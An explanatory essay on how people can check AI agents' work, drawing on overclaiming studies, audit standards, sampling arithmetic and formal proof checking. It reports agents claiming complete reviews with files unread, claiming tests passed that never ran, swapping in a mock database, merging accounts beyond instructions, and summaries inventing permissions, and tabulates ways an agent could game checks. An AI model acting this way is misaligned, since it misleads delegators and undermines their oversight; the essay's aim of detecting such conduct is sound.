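Someone has to estimate how likely a mistake is and how large the loss would be. The delegator can set some of these values in advance, for example by telling the agent to treat any damage to customer accounts as a large loss. But only the agent is present when it decides to merge accounts, so it would usually have to estimate the chance that the merge is wrong.

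With the other values unchanged, the migration belongs on the first page if that chance is above 0.1% ($4 ÷ $4,000). An agent that is certain the merge is safe might estimate a lower chance and leave the migration out. It probably wouldn't have run the migration if it had recognised the problem, so the errors it hasn't noticed are the ones it is most likely to leave out. Its estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 without anything in the report looking odd.

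Agents also fail to mention gaps that they could have found in their own records. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on tasks that required reading a set of files. In 67.9% of the runs, the agent left at least one of these files entirely unread. In 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs, depending on the model, the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. Agents that overclaimed were more likely to miss planted defects. An agent shouldn't omit an unread file from its report because the file seems unimportant, since it can't know what the file contained.

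### Categories that always appear

One answer is to take the choice away from the agent. The first page would always have the same four categories, whatever the agent thinks of their importance. For the longer run at the shop, it might look like this:

| Category | Entry | What could check or supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | The tests could not connect to a copy of the database | The harness's record of failed commands |
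| Departures from the instructions | Replaced the database with a mock; merged customer accounts | A comparison of the instruction with the trace |
| Unchecked claims | No test has logged a customer in through a real database | A search for the command that would verify the claim |
| Irreversible actions | Merged 340 pairs of accounts without a backup | The database's own log |

If a category is empty, the agent should keep the heading and write "None" under it. A missing heading could mean that nothing happened or that the agent forgot the category, but a reader can check "None" against the log.

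The harness can fill in part of the page without relying on the agent's judgment. For example, it could list the required files that the agent never opened, which would have exposed the gaps in the overclaiming study. A list of irreversible actions need not take much space. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, 0.3% of 355,942 tool calls matched a pattern for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a whole folder, or about one for every five sessions. But a pattern for terminal commands would miss other irreversible actions, such as sending an email.

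Some categories still need the agent's judgment. For example, an agent told to fix a login bug may merge accounts, treat the merge as part of the fix, and write "None" where it should have reported a departure from its instructions.

Fixed categories also add entries the developer doesn't need, because many failures are harmless, such as a mistyped command that the agent corrects at once. If these entries take two minutes to read per run, 100 runs cost the developer $200 in time, which is half the expected saving from one item like the migration. The greater danger is that the developer will stop reading the page.

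Grouping failures that the agent later resolved would shorten the list, but it could hide the failure that matters most. On the login task, the database connection failed and the tests later passed with a mock. A program that counted the failed connection as resolved would hide the best clue that the tests had used a mock. The harness should group a failure only if the same command later succeeded and the agent had not changed the test in between.

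Some systems already use fixed fields. *GenMem* (2026), a memory system for agents, has a model summarise each run under headings that include a failure signal and notes on weak evidence. The model has to name realistic remaining risks even when a run succeeds. This prevents an empty field, but every successful run then comes with a warning.

### Does a longer or better organised report help?

The categories determine what comes first. The delegator may still need more detail, and there are four main ways to provide it.

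| Design | What the delegator reads | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| One summary | A single account of the whole run | The agent's omissions are final unless the reader opens the trace |
| Layered detail | A short page, with a link from each claim to its evidence | The reader may not open the links, or a link may lead to weak evidence |
| Exceptions only | Whatever went wrong or looked unusual | An empty report looks the same whether the run was clean or the error went undetected |
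| Second model | Another model's account of the trace | The second model can make its own mistakes |

Few experiments have varied the length or structure of an agent's report and measured whether readers catch more errors. Xu and colleagues' study comes closest on length, but it measures what a model can learn from the report. In one part, the researchers kept the agent's original reports and added different summaries.

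| Summary added to the reports | Median length in characters | Reader's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 51.2% |
| Free-form | 1,573 | 51.8% |
| Structured | 3,184 | 59.7% |
| Aimed at kinds of information that reports often lack, short | 1,461 | 56.4% |
| Aimed at the same kinds, long | 5,694 | 68.6% |

An extra free-form summary gave readers almost nothing new. A slightly shorter summary that covered specific kinds of information did better. This supports using fixed categories, although the last two rows come from 112 checkpoints instead of 120. The largest gain also required the most reading.

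Specific categories lost their advantage in another test, where a model with access to the full record rewrote the reports at about their original length. Free-form rewrites raised the reader's score by 8.3 points, and rewrites targeting specific categories raised it by 8.5. The agents could therefore have conveyed more in the same space, but the test does not show that an agent would write such a report unaided.

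The second study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested summary structure. Twelve employees of a technology firm judged whether a web agent's answers were correct, using three kinds of handmade summary. They could also open the full trace.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged properly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 6.5 minutes |
| Short text with links to screenshots | 52% | 6.5 minutes |
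| List of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions | 65% | 8.7 minutes |

The percentages are 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgments, and each kind of summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. Still, a low score for the flowchart makes sense, because the flowchart shows little besides the agent's steps, and reasonable-looking steps had reassured people. One participant said that only the list showed what the agent had been unable to find.

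An agent should report its assumptions because they are easy to miss in a finished answer. In the first study, twelve people asked the agent to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets at an aquarium. For six of them, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three noticed. A category for unchecked claims would have shown the estimate to all six.

### Links from each claim to its evidence

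Participants also wanted an overview from which they could open the details. Several looked further only when something in the final answer seemed wrong, so a layered report depends on readers being able to notice signs of a problem on its first page.

The new interface in the third study linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant passages and screenshots in the trace. It marked each requirement with a green tick if it was met, a yellow question mark if unknown and a red cross if contradicted. Accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, while the average time to find an error fell from 271 seconds to 230. When people missed an error, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the ordinary display.

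The green ticks may explain part of this false reassurance. The researchers made the page by hand from the agent's account, so it showed a tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement. A link can help only if it leads to something that could contradict the claim. Participants could also redo the task in a browser, which may have narrowed the difference between the two displays.

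Claims about actions are fairly easy to link to the log. "Posted a comment on the pull request" can link to the command that posted it. "All tests pass" should link to the command that ran the tests, but *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* found that sometimes there was no such command. In one session with that claim, the agent had only searched through the test files. The paper suggests marking every claim about a result that no action in the log verifies. Yang and colleagues cite a similar recommendation to tie status reports to commands, diffs and checks of the final state.

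Few systems yet show what supports each claim. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to track evidence in agents' work, found that systems often record sources or tool calls but make limited use of them to do so.

### Reporting only the exceptions

If a report lists only what went wrong, a delegator with fifty finished runs can spend their time on the few with problems. This works only if failed runs contain recognisable errors, and they usually do. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), annotators marked at least one error in 97.3% of the research runs that ended in a wrong answer.

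Errors made up 17.4% of the steps in failed runs, but also 6.3% in successful ones. At those rates, a report that listed every error in a 200-step run would include about 35 after a failure and 13 after a success. The delegator would still have to work out which ones affected the result.

Some errors never reach the deliverable. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests whether data-analysis agents hold back when a step in the analysis is not valid. Experts read the final reports from 32 runs in which an agent had gone wrong at such a step. In 17, the report contained a forbidden conclusion or recommended a disqualified action. In the other 15, the agent had left out the invalid figure or used an acceptable substitute. Reporting all 32 as exceptions would be accurate, but nearly half of them would not change what the delegator should do with the result.

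Exceptions are harder to detect in long runs, where the delegator most needs help. Methods tested for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) located the decisive mistake in 35% to 50% of short runs but fewer than 15% of long ones. The paper's own method located it in just over 20% of long runs. At these detection rates, a report with no exceptions is weak evidence that a long run went well.

### A second model that reads the trace

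Another model can read a trace that is too long for a person, as Hugging Face's did after the attack. It can also select what belongs on the first page of the report and estimate whether a migration is wrong without relying on the reasoning that led the agent to run it, though a copy of the same model may well make the same mistake.

One way to reduce that risk is to have a model from another company review the work. In the pilot for *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026), OpenAI's and Anthropic's models reviewed each other's coding work. The reviewer found at least one material problem in 8 of 20 cases (95% confidence interval 19% to 64%). The pilot does not show whether anyone could have predicted which of the other 12 reviews to skip. A model from the same family as one of the two reviewers decided what counted as material, so the count may be biased.

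A second model that checks an agent's report can accept claims too readily. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge whether the log supported claims that simple matching could not settle. A person then checked 99 of these judgments without seeing the model's answers.

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Person: supported | 29 | 7 |
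| Person: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The model accepted 29 of the 36 claims that the person accepted and 37 of the 63 that the person rejected, so its approval has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4. That is weaker evidence than the weak signal in the earlier invented example. FaithDetector did far better on the same collection of sessions, but it used a much stronger model and considered each claim's scope and conditions. A delegator who receives a second model's approval needs to know which model it was and how it checked the claims.

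### How faithfully models summarise long runs

Whichever model writes the report has to condense a long record, and how many mistakes it makes depends heavily on how much it condenses at once. In the research systems that Hirsch and colleagues studied, 0.9% to 14.9% of sentences contained a mistake when a model condensed one document at a time. In one of these systems, the rate was 62.0% when the model condensed all the documents from a search together. These rates include citation errors, so not every mistake was a false statement.

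Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, tested summaries of whole runs. They collected 548 traces of agents answering questions and asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to explain each one directly. It produced no explanation for 99 traces (18%) after as many as 20 attempts, partly because the longest traces exceeded its input limit.

Their alternative works in stages:

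1. The model breaks the user's question into separate requirements.
2. At each step of the trace, it proposes which requirements the agent now treats as settled, and points to the evidence.
3. A program discards any proposal whose pointer does not lead to a suitable record.
4. Fixed rules compare the agent's behaviour with the evidence and label mismatches, such as a requirement that the agent treats as settled without any support.
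5. The model writes its explanation from this structured record instead of the raw trace.

This method produced an explanation for every trace. To measure accuracy, a person built the same kind of structured record by hand for 32 traces. On runs by one type of agent, the staged method matched 90% of the person's record, while a single request for the whole structure matched 7.5%. On another set of traces, the staged method matched only 64%. The 7.5% figure probably understates how well a model can summarise a run in plain prose, because the model had to fill in an elaborate custom format and any discrepancy within an item counted as an error. The comparison used a small model, and larger ones may need less help.

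Summaries also tend to leave out failed attempts. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) describes agents that continued their work from a model's summary of the earlier steps. These agents gave answers more readily but were right less often. Among 15 failed cases, the researchers found summaries that omitted failed attempts, which could lead the agent to repeat them. A delegator who read such a summary wouldn't learn about those attempts either.

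A summary can also add claims that the record does not support. When an agent's record grows too long for the model, the agent often writes a summary and continues from that. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) checked these summaries for unsupported statements about what the agent was allowed to do. Between 1.2% and 2.4% of the summaries contained an invented restriction, and 0.1% to 1.3% contained an invented permission. Two AI readers confirmed these cases, but they read only the summaries that a set of rules had flagged, so they may have missed others.

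Invented permissions are rare, but one could undermine the categories on the first page. If a summary written halfway through the shop's run wrongly records that the developer approved merging the accounts, the agent has no reason to list the merge as a departure from its instructions. The developer's original messages would expose the error if the harness keeps them and the program that fills in the page reads them instead of the summary.

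## What standards of evidence do auditors, code reviewers and laboratories offer?

A delegator has to decide how much evidence is enough before accepting an agent's work. Financial auditors make the same decision about companies' accounts, reviewers about colleagues' code, and inspectors about laboratory results. Their rules assume that whoever did the work may have made a mistake or may be hiding one, which is a good assumption to make about agents too. But the rules also assume that this person could lose a job or a licence, that somebody else checks the work, and that people can keep up with the checking. Agents face no penalties, one model may both write and review the work, and there is far more of it to check.

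### How much evidence, and how good

Most financial audits follow either the standards of the PCAOB, which regulates the auditors of US-listed companies, or the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), written by the IAASB, an international board. Both require sufficient and appropriate evidence. In the PCAOB's *AS 1105* and in ISA 500, sufficiency measures the quantity of evidence and appropriateness measures its quality, meaning its relevance to the claim and its reliability.

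An auditor needs more evidence when the risk of error is higher, and less corroboration when the evidence is better. However, more of the same evidence can't make up for poor quality. If the shop's login test uses a mock database, running it fifty times adds nothing to the first pass. Relevance also depends on timing, so a test run before the agent's last edit is weak evidence about the delivered code.

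In August 2026, IAASB (2026) proposed revisions to the international standard ISA 500 and two related standards, partly because companies now keep their records electronically. The draft, IAASB's *Proposed International Standard on Auditing 500 (Revised)* (2026), is open for comment until 15 December. The target for the final version is the last quarter of 2027, according to IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026). The existing ISA 500 applies until then.

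### Why a company's own word ranks low

Under AS 1105, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it. The company has an interest in the result and controls its own records. If cash is missing, the company's ledger may look normal, but a letter from its bank will probably show a different balance. Evidence that auditors obtain themselves also ranks above evidence they receive indirectly, and originals rank above copies.

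The standard describes several ways of obtaining evidence, and most have a counterpart in checking agents.

| Procedure | What the auditor does | Closest check on an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks the company's staff | Read the report, or ask the agent a question |
| Observation | Watches staff count the stock | Watch the agent work |
| Inspection | Examines records or assets | Read the diff or the harness's log |
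| Recalculation | Checks the arithmetic | Work out a rowing club member's balance again |
| Reperformance | Carries out the company's procedure independently | Run the tests on a clean copy of the code |
| Confirmation | Gets a written reply directly from an outside party | Look up the sent messages at the mail provider |

In an audit, asking company staff, which auditors call inquiry, is never enough by itself to support a conclusion about a significant claim. A delegator who accepts an agent's closing report without checking anything else has relied on inquiry alone. Agents deserve even less credit than staff, because an officer who misleads an auditor risks a penalty and an agent does not. Inquiry is still a good way to find out where to look, since the agent in Xu and colleagues' study correctly answered most direct questions about its work.

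A recent auditing rule covers electronic information that a company receives from outside and passes to its auditor, such as a downloaded bank statement. The auditor must find out how the company received and processed the information, then either test whether the company changed it or test the controls that would prevent changes. WICPA's *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025) says the requirement applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. Test output that reaches a delegator through an agent is the same kind of evidence. The agent that kept only the "Checked" line of a formatting report had changed an outside record before passing it on, and the harness's copy of the full command would have shown the filter.

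If two pieces of evidence conflict, the auditor must resolve the conflict and consider how it affects the rest of the audit. The rule makes sense for delegators too, because most of the faulty coding reports that Yang and colleagues found contained more than one unfaithful claim.

The ranking helps less when no outside source exists. A mail provider can confirm that a message went out, but nobody outside the run can confirm why an agent deleted a row.

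### Could a stranger follow the work?

Auditors must also document their own work. Under ISA 230 and the PCAOB's AS 1215, an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job must be able to understand from the file which procedures the team performed, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. AS 1215 also requires the file to show who did the work, who reviewed it, and when.

The shop's developer could apply this to the login fix by giving the pull request and its records to a colleague who can't question the agent. The colleague should be able to tell which tests ran on which commit, that a mock replaced the database, and who accepted the result. The agent's reports alone may not be enough, since language models given only such reports and the user's instructions scored about half marks in the experiment by Xu and colleagues.

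An audit file is useful because a trained person has organised it around the conclusions, so storing the whole trace does not satisfy the test, even if the trace contains every answer. The standard requires that an experienced reader can understand the file, but the shop's owner may be unable to follow it.

### How many claims to check

When there are too many items to check, auditors can examine a sample. If a fraction p of an agent's claims is false and the delegator checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false claim is:

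Chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The term (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that every claim in the sample is true. With 5% of claims false and 20 checks, that chance is 0.95²⁰ = 0.36, so the delegator finds at least one false claim 64% of the time. To raise that to 95%, the delegator needs 59 checks, the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is at most 0.05.

| Share of claims that are false | Chance that 20 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
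|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 20% | 99% | 14 |

About one in five of the claims Yang and colleagues used to test their detector were unfaithful, so checking a small sample would quickly reveal a problem on that scale. Rarer errors take many more checks to find.

The formula assumes a large pool of claims. In a report with 40 claims, two of them false, 20 checks would find at least one false claim 76% of the time, and 31 checks would do so 95% of the time. Most closing reports are much shorter. The median report in the coding sessions that Dhanorkar and colleagues analysed had four claims, so it makes more sense to check every claim in a report of that length. Sampling suits a long research report, or a month of short reports from the same agent.

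If 20 random checks find no false claims, the true share of false claims could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). This limit assumes that the checker recognises every false claim they examine. If 5% of claims are false and the checker recognises only half of them, the chance of finding one in 20 checks falls from 64% to 40%, and a 95% chance of finding one takes 119 checks instead of 59.

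Random sampling also treats a tidied date and a sent email as equally important. AS 1105 therefore allows auditors to examine every item above a certain amount, or any that look suspicious, though they can't project those results onto the remaining items. The rowing club's secretary should look at every sent message and could sample the 96 changed dates. But a random sample of 20 would have only a 21% chance of including M004's ambiguous date, and the secretary would still have to notice that it was wrong.

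Sampling works well for large volumes. When 5% of claims are false, about 59 checks are enough whether the agents made a thousand claims or a million. The results apply only to the process sampled, so the delegator needs a new sample after changing the model or its instructions. Sampling also leaves most individual errors in place, which is unacceptable for payments or deletions. AS 1105 allows auditors to examine every item when the risk is significant or a program can do the work, and a program can compare thousands of logged emails with thousands of approvals.

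### Why the agent must not choose the sample

AS 1105 leaves the selection to the auditor. This matters because the 64% chance of finding an error holds only if every claim is equally likely to be in the sample. Suppose a report makes 100 claims, five of them false, and the agent offers evidence for 20 as examples. It will probably pick claims for which it has good evidence, and the false ones are likely to be among the others. The delegator could check all 20 carefully and have almost no chance of finding an error, even if the agent did not intend to deceive.

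The same problem arises if the agent knows the selection in advance, because it can take more care over those items. A simple solution is for the harness or a short script to select the items at random after the agent submits its report.

The checker also needs to control the list that the sample is drawn from. Auditors test for overstatement and understatement separately. To test for overstatement, the secretary picks claims from the agent's report and checks them against the mailbox. This can reveal a reminder that the agent reported but never drafted, but not the one it sent to M004, because that one isn't in the report. To test for understatement, the secretary has to start from the mail provider's records and check whether each message appears in the report.

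### Small changes and a second reader

Code reviewers have no equivalent of AS 1105, but it is a widespread norm to keep changes small and have someone other than the author review them. The best-known evidence on size comes from Jason Cohen's *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006), which analysed about 2,500 reviews at Cisco. Reviewers found fewer defects per line as changes grew, and Cohen recommended reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, at under 500 lines an hour. His company sold code review software, and he could count only the defects that reviewers found. Large changes may also contain more routine lines, so reviewer fatigue may not explain all of the decline.

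Sadowski and colleagues reported in *Modern Code Review* (2018) that the median change at Google was 24 lines, far below that limit. The median pull request from Claude Code in Kraishan's 2025 data had 495 changed lines, which would take a reviewer about an hour at Cohen's maximum speed.

The size rule is easy to apply to agents, because an agent can split its work into smaller pull requests. But this produces more pull requests, and at the company He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of them as the number grew. Splitting can also hide a fault that appears only when the pieces run together.

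The second norm exists because authors tend to read what they meant to write. GitHub applies it to agents: when a project requires an approval, the delegator's doesn't count, which treats the person who gave the instruction as a kind of author. The norm is much less useful if the reviewer is another copy of the model that wrote the code, because the two may make the same mistakes.

Review between colleagues also works through reputation and learning. A developer who was embarrassed by a careless change is likely to check the next one. An agent usually starts its next run with no memory of an earlier mistake unless someone has added it to its instructions.

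### Laboratory records in ink

Code of Federal Regulations (2001) sets the US rules for recording data in laboratories that test the safety of drugs in non-clinical studies, such as those on animals. Staff must record data directly, promptly and legibly in ink, with the date and their signature or initials. Anyone who corrects an entry must leave the original readable and give a reason.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) summarises its requirements for drug manufacturers' data as ALCOA: attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. The agency published final guidance on them in *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018). FDAnews' *FDA Releases Data Integrity Guidance in Q&A Format* quotes the definition, which accepts a true copy in place of the original.

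| Principle | A good record of an agent's run | A poor one |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | Names the agent, the model version and the person who started the run | Shows every change under the secretary's own account |
| Legible | A reader can find the test command and its output | Hundreds of thousands of tokens with no index |
| Contemporaneous | The harness stores each result as it arrives | The agent describes its tests in a summary at the end |
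| Original | The stored output of the test program | "48 passed", retyped by the model |
| Accurate | The output matches what happened | The test never ran, but the record shows a pass |

An entry can meet all five principles and still support the wrong conclusion, as a faithful record of a mock test would.

For electronic records, eCFR's *Controls for closed systems*, part of the FDA rules known as 21 CFR Part 11, requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails that independently record when an operator creates, changes or deletes a record. Changes must not obscure earlier information, and a company must keep the trail at least as long as the record itself.

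Much of this applies directly to agents, because a harness can log each event without relying on the agent to record it. In long runs, the ban on erasing would mean keeping the original messages after the agent condenses them into a summary. A hash chain with an outside witness, covered earlier, would expose later changes to the log.

Part 11 requires written policies that hold people responsible for actions under their electronic signatures, in order to deter falsification. An agent can sign a log entry with a cryptographic key, but the signature identifies only the key, and it deters falsification only if a person is responsible for what the agent does with that key. If the rowing club's agent works through the secretary's account, the club should decide beforehand whether the secretary is that person.

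### What an audit of an agent would need

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 adapt these ideas to agents. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five things an investigator must establish after an incident. The third column applies them to the reminder the club's agent sent to M004.

| Requirement | Question | How the log could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It records a sent email but not the recipient |
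| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It omits an earlier attempt that a rule had blocked |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | It has no field for the secretary's approval |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It names the mail tool but not who gave the agent the task |
| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | The operator can edit it unnoticed |

If a rule depends on a field that is missing from every relevant entry, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent complied, however many events the log contains. Auditors apply a less strict version of this principle, that more evidence may not make up for poor quality.

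The evidence for the proposal is indirect. A scan of six open-source agent projects found 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that these counts don't measure auditability, but argue that insecure software is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. A second tool, Aegis, checks and logs each tool call before it runs. It blocked all 48 prepared attacks, wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, and added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. The attacks were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the sampling arithmetic above shows that the result would be compatible with missing up to 6% of attacks.

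The third tool embeds statistical patterns in text as agents write it, then uses them to identify which agent wrote each part when the logs are missing. It attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly under normal conditions. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, attribution to the right agent fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%. Rival methods reached at most 4.2%, but the tool's accuracy was still too low to assign blame.

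All three tools appear to come from the same group, since each one's lead author shares a surname with one of the paper's first three authors. The results show that detailed logging is fast enough to use. None of the experiments had auditors investigate an incident with and without the five kinds of evidence, so they don't show whether the framework leads to better verdicts.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common log format with mandatory fields for the agent's identity, the type of action and its outcome. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the body that develops internet standards, and it expires in February 2027.

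The proposals disagree about whether developers should log an agent's written reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises them to log it, including rejected plans. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures agents, opposes this in its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system. AIUC argues that the reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its output and can give false assurance, and that storing it creates privacy and security risks. It would rely instead on inputs, tool calls, permissions, approvals and results, and treat a model's summaries of its reasoning as unverified explanations.

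Under the auditors' rule on inquiry, a staff member's answer can point to evidence but should not support a conclusion by itself. The same rule can apply to an agent's reasoning. That favours keeping the reasoning where privacy allows, and clearly separating it from the tool results.

### AIUC-1 and who pays the auditor

AIUC created AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents, in 2025. It has more than 50 controls in six areas, including security, reliability and accountability (Zeltser, *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*). Certified agents undergo an annual audit and quarterly technical tests. For an agent that issues refunds, AIUC suggests evidence that the agent can use only approved tools within set limits, and a test in which the assessor tries to make it exceed those limits.

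The standard's requirements for records are weaker than an auditor might expect. *Log model activity*, a copy of one control on myctrl.tools, requires companies to log an agent's actions and outputs but lists protection against tampering as only supplemental. The typical evidence for logging is a screenshot of the code, the settings or some sample entries. Under AS 1105, that would be a copy of information from the company under audit, and the auditor would have to test its accuracy and completeness.

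A certificate also covers how a company controls its agent, not whether the agent's report on a particular run is true. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) lists tests for invented answers, data leaks, unsafe tool calls and hidden instructions that hijack the agent. Sigman does not mention comparing an agent's closing reports with its logs, though he presents the list as incomplete. He works for Schellman, the first firm AIUC accredited to do the audits.

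The independence problem is more serious. The company seeking the certificate chooses its auditor and decides which agent to submit. Sigman describes a four-to-eight-week process in which AIUC helps the company fix gaps in its controls and then runs the technical tests itself. Zeltser points out that AIUC also writes the standard, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that they make possible. He compares this to credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that they would bear the losses on a certified agent that failed. That gives AIUC a reason to be strict only about failures that lead to insurance claims, and a false report that nobody notices would not lead to one.

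Companies are already obtaining the certificate, including Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to audit firms and announced its own in May. But neither Sigman nor Zeltser gives failure rates for certified agents, so a buyer can't tell how much the certificate reduces risk. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly test results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

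## How can an agent's work be made cheap to check?

Besides checking only a sample of claims, a delegator can ask for work in a form that takes less effort to check. Some results are already easy to check. To find the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,051, a person could divide it by 2, 3, 5 and so on, and would succeed only at 83, the 23rd prime. Someone who receives the answer, 83 × 97, can confirm it with one multiplication. When the two primes have 300 digits each, nobody knows a way to find them from their product on ordinary computers in a reasonable time, but multiplying them still takes a fraction of a second.

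The person checking doesn't have to trust whoever found the factors or know how they found them. Adamczewski and Bloom call this a generator–verifier gap in *FrontierMath Erdős*, a test of AI systems on unsolved mathematical problems. Most open problems don't have one, because they ask for a proof that something is always true. Such checks can also be one-sided, with a program able to confirm that a proposed object works but not that no such object exists. Similarly, a successful login shows that Anna can get into the shop, but no number of successful logins shows that it keeps intruders out.

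### Formal proof

Experts can check a general proof, but it takes them a long time. In the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems, 30 referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three on each. Referees would have to repeat this work for every new system.

When a result has a formal proof, a computer does most of the checking. The mathematician or AI writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The papers ran to 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. A reader who only wants to know whether the results are correct can read the formal statements and rely on the kernel to check the proofs.

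In its next and much larger release, on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, after giving an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports.

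OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of release (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on it. A proof assistant's kernel would not have accepted an argument that depended on the wrong sign. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts. Accounts differ on who found the problems: Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

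The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing, so the model could produce manuscripts far faster than people could read them. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, went through 30 in his own field. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Alex Townsend of Cornell University argued that OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first. Delegators could likewise ask agents to deliver the verified parts of a job first, separately from the rest.

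### What the proof checker can't check

A Lean proof can pass the kernel without proving what the reader thinks it proves. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore use Comparator, a program designed to check proofs whose authors may be trying to cheat. Its defences have close equivalents in ordinary coding work.

| How a proof could cheat | Comparator's defence | A similar trick on the login task |
|---|---|---|
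| Prove a theorem that only resembles the problem | The statement must match a trusted copy | The agent rewrites the login test |
| Redefine a term so that the statement becomes trivial | Every definition must match the trusted copy | The agent keeps the test but replaces the database with a mock |
| Assume the result or leave a gap | The proof may use only three standard assumptions | The agent skips the test, so it can't fail |
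| Switch off the kernel's check | Comparator runs the whole proof through the kernel again, outside the agent's workspace | The agent reports a pass from its own environment |

gasstationmanager (2026), in *Updates*, a blog post, recommends a similar arrangement for anyone who has an AI write Lean proofs. The theorem statements go in a folder of their own, and a program checks the finished proofs against them. The author warns that newcomers may trust a proof simply because Lean accepts it.

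Someone still has to check that the trusted statement is what the delegator meant. Bloom, who runs a website that collects the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, read all 18 test statements that software had translated into Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom also describe an earlier project in which an agent resolved nine formal statements drawn from seven Erdős problems, but only four of those problems were clearly settled. One of the others asked about the "density" of a set of numbers, which has several definitions. The agent disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, and it remains open under a third. The kernel accepted both proofs, but a mathematician had to decide which question Erdős had asked.

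Reading one statement usually takes far less time than reading a long proof, so the check still saves a lot of time. But it covers only correctness. Bloom is confident that the proofs GPT-6 Astra found in his test are right, but says that mathematicians still have to digest their ideas. A delegator who accepts code because it passed a perfect check would face the same problem when the code needed changing.

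### Preparing ordinary work for checking

Few delegators can ask for a formal proof, but they can decide what will count as success before the agent starts. For the login task, the developer could write down four checks:

- Anna can log in with capitals in her address.
- Anna can't log in with the wrong password.
- Anna can reset her password with capitals in her address.
- The shop refuses an address that belongs to no customer.

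The third check would have exposed the second copy of the email lookup, which an agent that reads only the login page would miss. The checks should be stored where the agent can't edit them, for the same reason that Comparator keeps its own copy of the statement. The developer can also have the agent run the checks on the old code, where the first and third should fail.

Developers rarely write tests before they ask an AI for code, according to a survey cited in *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper arguing that research on coding agents neglects their users. If the AI writes the tests too, the user has to check them as well as the code.

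Splitting the output into parts also makes checking easier if the delegator can accept or reject each part separately. The rowing club's agent could deliver the corrected dates, then the list of expired members, then the draft reminders. The secretary would compare the dates with the old spreadsheet and, if M118 was missing, could stop before the agent drafted any reminders. Each part should list the parts it depends on. When OpenAI found the sign error, the links between manuscripts showed that two more had to be removed.

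An agent can deliver the script that produces each number and chart in its report, along with the data. Suppose a report on the shop contains a chart of failed logins per month. The developer can run the script on a fresh copy of the server's log and compare the charts. This would expose invented numbers, old data or a figure that the agent retyped wrongly. It would not expose a script that counts failed attempts when the report describes the figure as a count of customers. To catch that, the developer has to read the line that does the counting, which is still much quicker than counting by hand.

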